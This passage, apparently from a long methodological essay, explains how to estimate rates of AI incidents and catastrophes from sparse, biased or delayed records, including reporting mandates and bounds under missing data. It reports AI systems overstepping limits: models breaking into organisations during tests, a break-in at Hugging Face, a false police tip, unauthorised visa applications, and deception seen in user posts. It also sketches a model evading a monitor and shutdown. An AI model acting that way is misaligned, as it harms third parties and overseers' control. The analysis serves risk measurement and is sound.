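Measuring exposure in conversations instead of years gives a tiny upper limit per conversation, but that limit has to be multiplied by a huge number of future conversations. The upper limit on the expected number of catastrophes next year is three times next year's use divided by all past use. If use doubles every year, next year's use is about as large as all past use combined, so the limit stays at about three catastrophes however many years pass without a recorded catastrophe.

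These limits also assume that new systems are no more dangerous than old ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on carrying evidence over from one version of a driverless car to the next, assuming the changes were improvements. That assumption is often reasonable for a car, since a version that drives better should crash less. But a chatbot that gets better at biology may make fewer mistakes in students' homework and also give more useful help to someone planning an attack.

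An analyst can allow for this by counting only the exposure of systems capable of causing the catastrophe in question. If models that could really help with a biological weapon have existed for six months, the limit is six attacks a year. Earlier years without attacks still provide a baseline for attacks without AI, but very little evidence of how much AI adds.

### Failures that cluster

The rule of three assumes that catastrophes happen independently. Salako and Zhao give several reasons to doubt this for software. A driverless car that runs into unfamiliar conditions may make one mistake after another. An initial failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make later failures more likely.

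Clustering makes a clean record more likely at the same average rate. If catastrophes come in clusters of three, the three that the high-risk model predicts amount to one cluster on average. The chance of seeing none is then 37%, and a clean record favours the low-risk model by 2.7 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

This is a serious concern for AI because millions of people use copies of the same model, and many copies might fail at once for the same reason in a war or a bank run. A million conversations on an ordinary day are a poor test of how the model behaves in such a crisis. The number of such crises the model has been through, which may be zero, is a better measure of its exposure to these failures.

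Salako and Zhao also found that a clean record can justify less confidence in a system than a record with a few failures. A few isolated failures in a long test suggest that failures don't come in clusters, which makes the successful runs more informative. After a test with no failures, the system may not yet have met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly. The result applies only in some scenarios and to worst-case confidence, so it is no reason to prefer systems that fail.

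### When nobody would be left to count

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records are also biased because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it. All observers therefore find a past without one, no matter how common such catastrophes are.

In the simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting during some period, and an eruption would wipe out humanity 90% of the time. There is then a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption with survivors, and a 45% chance that nobody survives. Among the histories with survivors, only 1 in 11 includes an eruption (5% out of 55%). The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This gap grows without limit as the chance of survival shrinks toward zero, so they conclude that the past is no guide to events that would certainly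 kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this leaves out the evidence from survival. Suppose geologists find two eruptions in 22 such periods, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Given that humanity survived, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Overall, the evidence favours 1/11, the frequency in the record, by about 5,000 to 1. Thomas points out that a Martian watching from a safe distance would reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

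*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection using a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who plan to keep the same gun for the next round have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. But players who learn nothing from surviving the first round have no reason to keep the same gun. A commenter who had defended the opposite view later withdrew the argument.

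Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, but under the main theories, surviving a possible catastrophe is evidence that the risk was lower. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* compares two of these theories. Under one, people should reason as if they were a random observer in whichever universe is real, while the other gives extra weight to universes with more observers. In the post's example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Under both theories, having survived it favours the lower risk by 90 to 1.

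*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends a version of the original argument, suggesting that if there are many worlds like ours, some will survive even a very high risk of nuclear war, so our survival is poor evidence that the risk was low. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that the effect can appear if there are many inhabited planets, but only if people treat themselves as randomly chosen from observers living at the same point in their planets' histories. There seems little reason to choose such a narrow group. The objections seem stronger, above all the roulette example, in which players die because they ignore their own survival as evidence.

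The dispute sometimes makes little difference to the numbers. To avoid the selection effect, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) based its limit on cosmic disasters on the Earth's relatively late formation instead of its survival. According to Thomas, the limit was an average of at most one disaster every 2.5 billion years in any one place, at 95% confidence. Applying the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang gives a limit of one every 4.5 billion years.

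For AI, the argument could apply only to scenarios that leave no observers, such as a system that kills everyone. Plenty of people would remain to record a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, a long blackout or a failed attempt by an AI system to seize power.

Even for extinction, four years is too short for the dispute to change a forecast much. Surviving that long is only 1.46 times as likely at a risk of 1% a year as at 10%. Ćirković and colleagues would ignore that factor, and Thomas would use it. Humanity's much longer record doesn't help either, because it only covers hazards that existed all that time. By the rule of three, surviving for 200,000 years implies a risk from those hazards of less than about 1 in 67,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, explicitly exclude human-made risks from their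 version of this estimate.

Ordinary survivorship bias is a bigger problem for AI. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack, which is no evidence that the diet is healthy. A regulator would make the same mistake by looking only at AI systems still on the market, because companies tend to withdraw or change a system after a disaster. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete and leaves them with only clean records. The remedy is to include the exposure and failures of withdrawn systems, unless good evidence shows that the redesign fixed the problem.

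### Near misses and precursors

A precursor is an event that goes part of the way towards a catastrophe, such as the four known cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so there is something to count. If ν is the rate of precursors and c is the chance that a precursor turns into a catastrophe, then

λ = ν × c

Suppose a complete record of 100 units of exposure has 20 precursors and no catastrophes, so the precursor rate ν is about 0.2 per unit. If one precursor in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate λ is about 0.0002 per unit, which is 1/150 of the upper limit of 0.03 given by the rule of three.

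That figure of one in 1,000 can't be estimated from this record, though. None of the 20 precursors led to a catastrophe, so the rule of three puts c below 3/20, or 15%. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives the same limit as before, 0.03. Counting precursors improves the estimate only if the analyst has some other way to learn c.

One way to estimate c, the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe, is to test the safeguards that stand between the two. Suppose a model that escapes from a test can do serious damage only if a monitor misses it (10%), the staff fail to shut it down in time (20%) and the target's own defences fail (5%). If these failures are independent, c is their product, 0.1%. But a model that can fool the monitor may also be good at avoiding a shutdown and getting past defences. If the chances of those two failures rise to 80% and 50% once the monitor has failed, c is 4%, and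 the estimated rate of catastrophes is 40 times higher.

If testers have never seen any of several safeguards fail, they can estimate the product of the failure rates by multiplying random draws from each rate's full distribution. This is better than using the rule of three to set an upper limit for each rate and multiplying the limits, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns compounds the pessimism. With uniform priors, the chance that the true product of two rates exceeds the product of their 95% limits is only about 0.8%, not 5%.

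A high estimate of a rate isn't always the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gives the baby less than a 2% chance of having the disorder. Their estimate of the false-positive rate, based on a prior informed by medical experts, gives a 5.3% chance. Similarly, someone who assumed a high false-alarm rate for an AI monitor that had never raised a false alarm could dismiss its first real warning.

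Precursors are also easier to miss than catastrophes. If the record includes only one in ten precursors, 200 actually occurred. If c is estimated from safeguard tests, correcting for the missed precursors makes the estimated rate of catastrophes ten times higher. If the only evidence about c is that no precursor has led to a catastrophe, the correction lowers the limit on c to 1.5% and leaves the limit on λ at 0.03.

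Extrapolating from precursors requires two more assumptions. The first is that every route to a catastrophe passes through a type of event that somebody counts. Counts of escapes from tests, for example, don't help estimate the risk that a user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. The second is that c, the chance that a precursor ends in a catastrophe, stays the same. A more capable model could do more damage after the same kind of escape, so risk could rise even as precursors fall. If escapes halve but each becomes five times as likely to end in a catastrophe, the risk is 2.5 times higher.

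Analysts also have to decide what would have happened in each near miss if nobody had intervened. Salako and Muhammad discuss the example of a safety monitor that can override a driverless car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Researchers have to simulate the car's path without the intervention, including how other road users might have reacted, and the answer depends on the simulation.

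The log has to contain the data such a simulation needs. If a log lists four monitor failures but doesn't record whether the monitor missed a danger or braked unnecessarily, there could have been four near misses or none. Salako and Muhammad found that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

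## Changes in the count when reporting becomes mandatory

When a law starts to require incident reports, the recording probability p goes up, so the count rises even if AI systems cause no more harm. Several such laws have taken effect since 2025, and others start in 2027 and 2028. They cover different incidents, so the size of the increase depends on the law.

### The rules in December 2026

One of the EU AI Act's two reporting duties, in Article 55, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes this wording and adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission issued a reporting form that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published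 reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Act's fines for these developers started a year after the duty, so reporting may have risen twice, first when the duty began and again when the fines did.

Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 73*). The limit for a death is ten days (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

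Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that general start date (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Holistic AI's *Article 113*). Until then, companies probably have little or nothing to report under Article 73.

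In the United States, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, starts on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

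The federal government has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021, but it has mostly relied on voluntary reports for other AI systems. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices and a White House task force's statement that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force had only just begun to design a disclosure process.

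| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Authorities need not publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest disruption | Authorities need not publish reports |
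| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | A yearly report to the legislature from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at immediate risk | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2028 |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles, to the road safety regulator | Five days for the most serious crashes, under the June 2025 version | The regulator publishes crash data |
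| Federal practices, October 2026 | Developers of advanced AI agents, to three federal agencies | Voluntary | Reports go to the agencies |

The yearly state totals will also leave out incidents that officials haven't reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* describes a report on incidents that the Office of Emergency Services *has reviewed*, and New York's report will have the same limit. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the public can also submit incidents, but the state's office only has to review those from developers. Hiring more reviewers could therefore raise the published count.

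### What the mandates miss

New York's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

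California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The best-known AI incident of the summer could therefore be included in the EU's confidential count but missing from California's. New York's definitions largely follow California's, so a similar break-in next year would probably not count there either. The October federal practices are much broader and cover significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

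California's p is close to zero by design for break-ins that injure nobody, so if the state's first yearly report shows no incidents, that won't be evidence that models stayed inside their test environments in 2026.

The definition of a reportable incident may soon change. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. In November, California published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A broader definition would make the count jump again. Officials could keep the figures comparable by marking which new reports would also have met the old definition.

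Some organisations also fail to report what the law clearly covers. California's agencies must tell the state's technology department every year which high-risk automated decision systems they use. They reported none one year and six the next, including systems they had failed to report the first time (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). These are counts of systems, not incidents, but a researcher might use them to measure exposure. Anyone who took them at face value would conclude that the state had just started using high-risk AI.

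Developers can report only the incidents they know about, and they often can't see how people use open-weight models, which run on users' own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues for reporting duties along the whole supply chain. It also argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. A company that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report. Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew.

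### A step in the recording probability

The simplest model of a new mandate assumes that p, the share of incidents that get reported, rises once, when the law takes effect. Suppose reports of some type of AI incident rise from 10 to 60 a year while exposure grows by half. If p was 0.2 before the mandate, the 10 reports represent 50 incidents. At the same true rate per unit of exposure, there would be 75 incidents in the later year. If p is now 0.8, 60 of them get reported. The sixfold increase in reports then comes entirely from greater exposure (1.5 times) and more complete reporting (4 times).

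For other values, with 1 for the year before the mandate and 2 for the year after,

λ₂/λ₁ = (y₂/y₁) / [(E₂/E₁) × (p₂/p₁)]

Here the reports per unit of exposure quadrupled. The true rate doubled if p only doubled, but it halved if p rose eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.8. An official could announce the same sixfold increase in incidents in either case.

Chance adds more uncertainty, mostly because there were only 10 reports in the first year. Even if p went from exactly 0.2 to exactly 0.8, the 90% interval for the ratio of the new true rate to the old one runs from about 0.6 to 1.8. Replacing these values with the priors Beta(4, 16) and Beta(16, 4), which have the same means, widens the interval to between about a third and 2.4.

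The count may also rise gradually. When the EU's high-risk rules take effect, they will exempt most systems already on the market until a provider significantly changes their design. Suppose the rules cover 30% of use in the first year and 60% in the second, and companies report 80% of the incidents they have to. Overall p is then 24% in the first year and 48% in the second, so the count doubles even though the law, the true incident rate and companies' compliance stay the same.

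### Telling better reporting from more harm

One way to separate a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting is to keep the old record running alongside the new one. If a volunteer database recorded the 10 incidents before the mandate, and its contributors carry on as before, it should record about 15 the next year if the true rate is constant, and 60 if the rate quadrupled. A count of 16 would favour a constant rate over a quadrupled one by nearly 100 to one, but would hardly distinguish a constant rate from a 30% increase.

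Matching the two records gives a further check. If 12 of the database's 16 incidents are also among the 60 official reports, the official record contains 75% of the incidents in the database, and the database contains 20% of those in the official record. This check requires the lists to be independent, and they stop being independent if volunteers start copying official reports or stop submitting incidents because a regulator already has them.

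Another option is to count only the most serious events, such as deaths, as in the comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. People almost always reported these even before the law, so a jump in the count is much more likely to reflect a real increase. But the counts are small, which makes the evidence weak. If deaths rise from 4 to 7 while exposure grows by half, that favours a constant rate over a quadrupled one by only about five to one. Deaths may also follow a different trend from milder harms.

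Audits can measure p directly, but they must also cover the period before the mandate. Suppose auditors find 25 incidents from each year, and the records contain 5 of those from the first year and 20 of those from the second. That matches the assumed rise from 20% to 80%, but with a uniform prior, the 90% interval for the first figure is roughly 10% to 36%. A larger audit of the earlier year would help most, if the evidence still exists. The October practices for developers include preserving evidence and keeping tamper-resistant logs, which would make such audits possible. Auditors can't measure a company's p for 2026 this way if the company deletes that year's logs before anyone samples them.

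### Interrupted time series and change points

An interrupted time series uses the counts before a known date to predict what would have happened without the change. A simple version for monthly counts is

log(expected count) = log(E) + a + bt + cD

where t is the month, and D is 0 before the mandate and 1 from then on. The term b allows for a steady trend, and c measures the jump. In the example, the jump should be about fourfold, so c is about log 4, or 1.4.

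The model estimates a jump in λ × p. To attribute it to reporting, the analyst has to assume the true rate didn't change in the same month. That assumption would fail if developers released a more dangerous model that month, or if the law made them more careful. Comparing the count with incidents involving similar systems outside the law's scope can help. If those incidents jump as well, the cause is probably something other than the mandate.

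Abraham and colleagues ran a simpler before-and-after test on self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They chose 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, and compared the six months before each with the six months after. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even Cruise's suspension showed up as an increase in risk, because of the news coverage.

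The lack of significant effects is weak evidence that regulation did nothing, although the paper calls it informative. The database has 75 incidents over 128 months, or about 3.5 in a typical six-month window. Even an increase from 3 incidents to 11 would just miss significance in an exact test, before any correction for testing 17 events. Uber's fatal crash and its suspension of testing fell in the same month, March 2018, so the method gave both the same estimated effect.

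The database had no incidents in 57% of months. If incidents arrived independently at a constant average rate, 56% of months would be empty by chance, so the empty months are poor evidence that the risk had fallen.

The same kind of test showed a significant fall in deepfake incidents after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But there was very little to reduce, since the database recorded only about 0.2 a month in those early years. The test also used counts adjusted for media attention and exposure, so the apparent fall may come from the adjustment.

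Change-point models are useful when the date of a shift is unknown. They divide a series into segments, each with its own average, and choose the dates that minimise

sum of squared distances from the segment averages + penalty × number of changes

Without the penalty, the model would put a break almost everywhere. In the example with 10 and then 60 reports a year, a break at the start of the mandate reduces the squared distances by about 104, so the model includes it if the penalty is below about 104.

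Abraham and colleagues used a fast version of this method, PELT, to compare the news-based database with California's collision reports, and found that few of the breaks coincided. They set the penalty at 2.43, which seems low, because pure noise would often produce a break at that penalty in a series scaled to a variance of one. They also tuned the penalty to make the breaks line up with known events, so the alignment isn't independent evidence that the breaks are real.

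The paper links one of the breaks in California's data, in August 2023, to Cruise's suspension, but Cruise didn't stop driving until October. The date may be imprecise, or the break may reflect more driving, since August 2023 was also the month with the most autonomous miles. A break that a change-point model finds near the start of a mandate needs the same scrutiny, because the model doesn't identify what caused it.

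### Late reports

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police department learned of it in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Anyone counting July's incidents at the end of August would have missed this one.

A reporting deadline would have shortened this delay only a little. The Article 73 deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the RAISE Act's 72 hours run from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Either rule could have shortened only the time between late September and early October. To shorten the rest of the delay, companies would have to check their transcripts sooner.

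Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. The standard correction, called nowcasting, uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If a share F of a month's eventual reports has normally arrived by this point, the analyst divides that month's current count by F.

For self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days. They fitted a log-normal curve, which suits delays that are mostly short but occasionally very long. Its parameters imply a median of about 17 days and the following corrections.

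| Time since the incident | Share of reports received | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59% | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 74% | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 88% | 1.1 |

They corrected only the latest six months, on the basis that 95% of reports had arrived within six months. The fitted curve implies that 18% were still to come at that point, so the counts for slightly older months may also be too low. But the delays seem to include follow-up articles about incidents already in the database. Only the first report determines when an incident enters the count, and first reports presumably arrive sooner.

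Dividing by F also does not correct a month with no reports, because zero divided by 0.59 is still zero. A better method is to put F into the likelihood, which makes the expected count Eλp × F. If a month with complete reports averages 0.6 recorded incidents, the chance of recording none is 55%. When reports are only 59% complete, the chance is 70%, so an empty month is weaker evidence of a low rate. F corrects only for incidents that will eventually reach the record, so the analyst still needs p to account for the rest.

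Analysts also have to measure reporting delays using incidents old enough for their late reports to have arrived. Every known delay for incidents from the past three months is under three months, so an analyst who used only those incidents would conclude that reports always come quickly.

A mandate can speed up reporting, which would make the old correction for delays too large. Suppose 90% of reports arrive within a month under the mandate, up from 59% before, and the latest month has 5 reports so far. The old correction would estimate an eventual total of 8.5 for that month instead of 5.6. After a law takes effect, analysts therefore need to estimate the delays again, and they may have to wait months for enough data. Abraham and colleagues list delays that vary over time as future work.

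The choice of date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by the date of the report, they found a decline. When they counted by the date of the incident, they found an increase of 44% about every 37 months using one of their models, although a straight-line fit to similar data showed no clear trend. The incident date is usually the right choice for measuring risk, while the report date is more useful for studying when people report.

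### Surges after publicity

A well-publicised incident can raise p without any new law. Matias and Zhang describe how, after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's searches of old transcripts, for example, turned up a case from January. In October the company disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website in May and August. Counted by report date, all these incidents fall in the second half of 2026, which makes it look as though models suddenly began to misbehave that summer.

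Sorting incidents by the date they happened removes part of the surge. In the earlier example, suppose 20 of the 60 reports in the first year of the mandate describe incidents from previous years, leaving 40 for the new year. At p = 0.8, those 40 reports represent 50 incidents, compared with 75 if the rate had stayed constant. The true rate has therefore fallen by a third, even though the regulator received six times as many reports as before.

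However, sorting by date doesn't make p equal across months. A company that searches its transcripts from 2026 but has deleted those from 2024 will find more incidents from 2026, even if both years had the same number. If companies search less in 2027 as publicity fades, the count may fall and give the impression that their models have become safer.

Governments often pass or tighten reporting rules just after a scandal, when people are already reporting more. New York's mandate will start less than six months after the Hugging Face disclosure. Suppose p for some type of incident was 0.2 in 2025, rose to 0.6 in late 2026 because of the publicity, and reaches 0.8 under the new law. Analysts would attribute a fourfold increase in reporting to the law if they compared with 2025, but an increase of only a third if they compared with late 2026. The interrupted time series has the same problem,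 because its trend line would include the surge. Analysts can give the months of the surge their own value of p, or leave them out and check how much the estimate changes.

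## Bounds when the reporting process is unknown

An analyst who gives the months after a scandal their own value of p still has to choose that value, and for most AI harms there are no audits, independent lists or planted cases to base it on. Even without these, the records rule out some answers. Partial identification, an approach developed by the economist Charles Manski, gives the range of values that the data and a few stated assumptions allow, instead of a single estimate.

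### Why the missing incidents are different

Many methods for filling gaps in data assume that values are missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely believable outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is almost certainly false for AI incidents, because severity affects which ones are missing. A death, for example, is more likely to make the news than a wrong word in a medical note.

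Whether an incident is recorded also depends on who was harmed and by whom. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that news-based databases over-represent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, every incident involving children came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so harm that only the child knew about is absent. *The Agent Incident Registry* gets its largest block of records from a single research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear in it more often.

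A common remedy is to reweight the records by observable traits, such as country. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in English-speaking countries, 10% of them severe, and another 1,000 happen elsewhere, 30% of them severe, so 20% of all incidents are severe. A database records 40% of severe incidents and 20% of mild ones in the English-speaking countries, but only 4% and 2% elsewhere. It therefore has 220 incidents from English-speaking countries, of which 40 are severe, and 26 from other countries, of which 12 are severe.

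In the raw data, 21% of incidents are severe, which is almost exactly the true share. This is only because two errors happen to cancel out. The database over-represents severe incidents, but it also over-represents the countries where they are rarer. Giving the two regions equal weight corrects only the second error, which raises the figure to 32%.

The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that reweighting becomes more believable as researchers record more background traits. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) reply that this claim has no general foundation, and that data can be missing at random when researchers condition on a few traits but not when they condition on more. They worry that AI developers, who have data on huge numbers of traits, will wrongly conclude that missing data is no longer a problem.

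In May 2024 election polling, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Pollsters weight their samples, which assumes that people who respond have the same preferences as similar people who don't. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

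Manski starts with what the data show when the analyst assumes nothing about the missing cases. For the share of incidents that are severe, the starting point is

true share = p × (share among recorded incidents) + (1 − p) × (share among unrecorded incidents)

Suppose 30% of the incidents in a register are severe, and the analyst is confident that the register contains at least a quarter of all incidents. If it contains exactly a quarter, the severe incidents on record make up 7.5% of all incidents. The unrecorded incidents could all be mild, which leaves the true share of severe incidents at 7.5%, or all be severe, which raises it to 82.5%. If the register contains more than a quarter of all incidents, the possible range narrows within these bounds.

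The limits are 75 percentage points apart, the same as the share of incidents that are missing. Several more years of records with the same coverage would not narrow this gap, but further assumptions can.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Possible severe share |
|---|---|
| None | 0–100% |
| The register contains at least a quarter of all incidents | 7.5–82.5% |
| Severe incidents are at least as likely to be recorded as mild ones | 7.5–30% |
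| Severe incidents are at most three times as likely to be recorded | 12.5–30% |
| Severe and mild incidents are equally likely to be recorded | 30% |

Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Only the last row of the table gives a single number, and few people who know how incidents reach the news would believe its assumption. Readers can use the result from the last row whose assumption they accept.

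The third row assumes monotonicity, which specifies the direction of a bias but not its size. This assumption accounts for most of the narrowing of the bounds, because it rules out missing incidents being more severe than recorded ones. It seems safe for robotaxi crashes but is doubtful for chatbots, because emotional dependence can do serious damage over months without producing anything to report. If severe incidents were *less* likely to be recorded, the share would be between 30% and 82.5%. An analyst can calculate separate bounds for sudden and slow harms to avoid relying on one assumption for both.

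The fourth row limits how much the recording rates of severe and mild incidents can differ. Dominitz and Manski use similar limits, which they call bounded-variation assumptions, and suggest that pollsters base theirs on follow-up studies of people who didn't respond. For AI incidents, even a small audit could help. The 7.5% limit, for example, requires that the register contains every severe incident and that severe incidents are 5.3 times as likely to be recorded as mild ones. An audit that found a few severe incidents missing from the register would rule that out.

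A second register can also narrow the range. Suppose an official register contains at least 60% of the same set of incidents, and 10% of its records are severe. On its own, this register implies that the true share of severe incidents is between 6% and 46%. The true share must lie within both registers' ranges, so it is between 7.5% and 46%. Unlike capture-recapture, this method doesn't require independent registers or matched records. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the coverage assumptions would be wrong.

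Sampling error usually matters much less than the missing incidents. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) describes Imbens and Manski's standard method, which extends the range slightly at each end to account for sampling error. If the 30% came from a random sample of 200 records, the range of 7.5% to 82.5% would become about 6% to 84%.

### Bounds on a trend

The same approach works for changes over time. Comparing counts from before and after a mandate took a single value for the change in p, but bounds need only a range. If p in the later period was between a and b times its earlier value, then, per unit of exposure,

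recorded change / b ≤ true change ≤ recorded change / a

*Scheming in the wild* reports a search of the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems deceiving users or working against their wishes. The search found 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that seemed to report such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

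If p rose by no more than 1.7 times, the number of incidents rose at least 2.9-fold. But p may also have fallen, because people stop posting about things they have come to expect. If it fell by no more than half, incidents rose at most 9.8-fold. p would have had to rise at least 4.9-fold in five months for incidents not to have increased.

The upper limit of 1.7 is debatable. The share of these posts with convincing evidence tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Scheming may have become more common, or users may have learned to attach better screenshots, in which case p for convincing reports rose faster than the number of posts. The study also does not measure exposure. If people used AI agents three times as much by March, a 2.9-fold increase in incidents would mean that the rate per use had barely changed.

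### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel when analysts compare two periods. This is correct if p stays the same, but there are often reasons to expect p to change. For example, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

Their study of chatbots and self-harm is a good test of the argument. It estimates from usage that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million between 2024 and 2025, while all conversations seeking support rose from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level (1.7/3, which the paper inverts as 3/1.7).

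Tipping-point analysis calculates how large an error would have to be to overturn a result. Here it would have to be a factor of 1.8, or 1 divided by 0.55. For example, if the method caught 90% of harmful conversations in 2024 but only 50% in 2025, harm per conversation didn't fall. An error of that size sounds quite possible, but how likely it is depends on what would have to cause it.

According to OpenAI, 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with the number of US chatbot users to estimate the number of such conversations, then multiplied by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October.

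An error in the 0.15% figure does not change harm per conversation, even if the error affects only one year. If the correct figure for 2024 were 0.1%, there would have been fewer conversations that year and proportionally fewer harmful ones. Total harm would then have risen 2.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold, but harm per conversation would still have fallen to 55% of its earlier level.

The fall comes entirely from OpenAI's test results. By the study's user numbers, a little over half of the 2025 conversations were from August onwards, and about 12% of those count as harmful. Without a fall, that figure would be 60%, as it was before GPT-5. A 1.8-fold error for the whole year therefore requires a roughly fivefold error in the later test results. An error that large seems unlikely for ChatGPT itself, even though some users may have kept using older models and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on conversations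 like those in its tests.

Other chatbots are a bigger problem, because the study applies ChatGPT's results to all of them. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. As a rough check, suppose it had 80% of conversations in 2024 and 60% in 2025, and the study's figures are right for ChatGPT. If nothing is known about the other chatbots, harm per conversation in 2025 across all chatbots could have been anywhere from 0.29 to 1.25 times its 2024 level, so it may have risen.

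If we also assume that the other chatbots, taken together, did not become more harmful per conversation, the upper limit drops to 0.88. There was then a fall even if all their conversations were harmful in both years. This assumption is plausible but not certain. If users moved from general-purpose chatbots to companion apps with weaker safeguards, average harm per conversation could rise even if every app improved.

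### Probabilities and E-values

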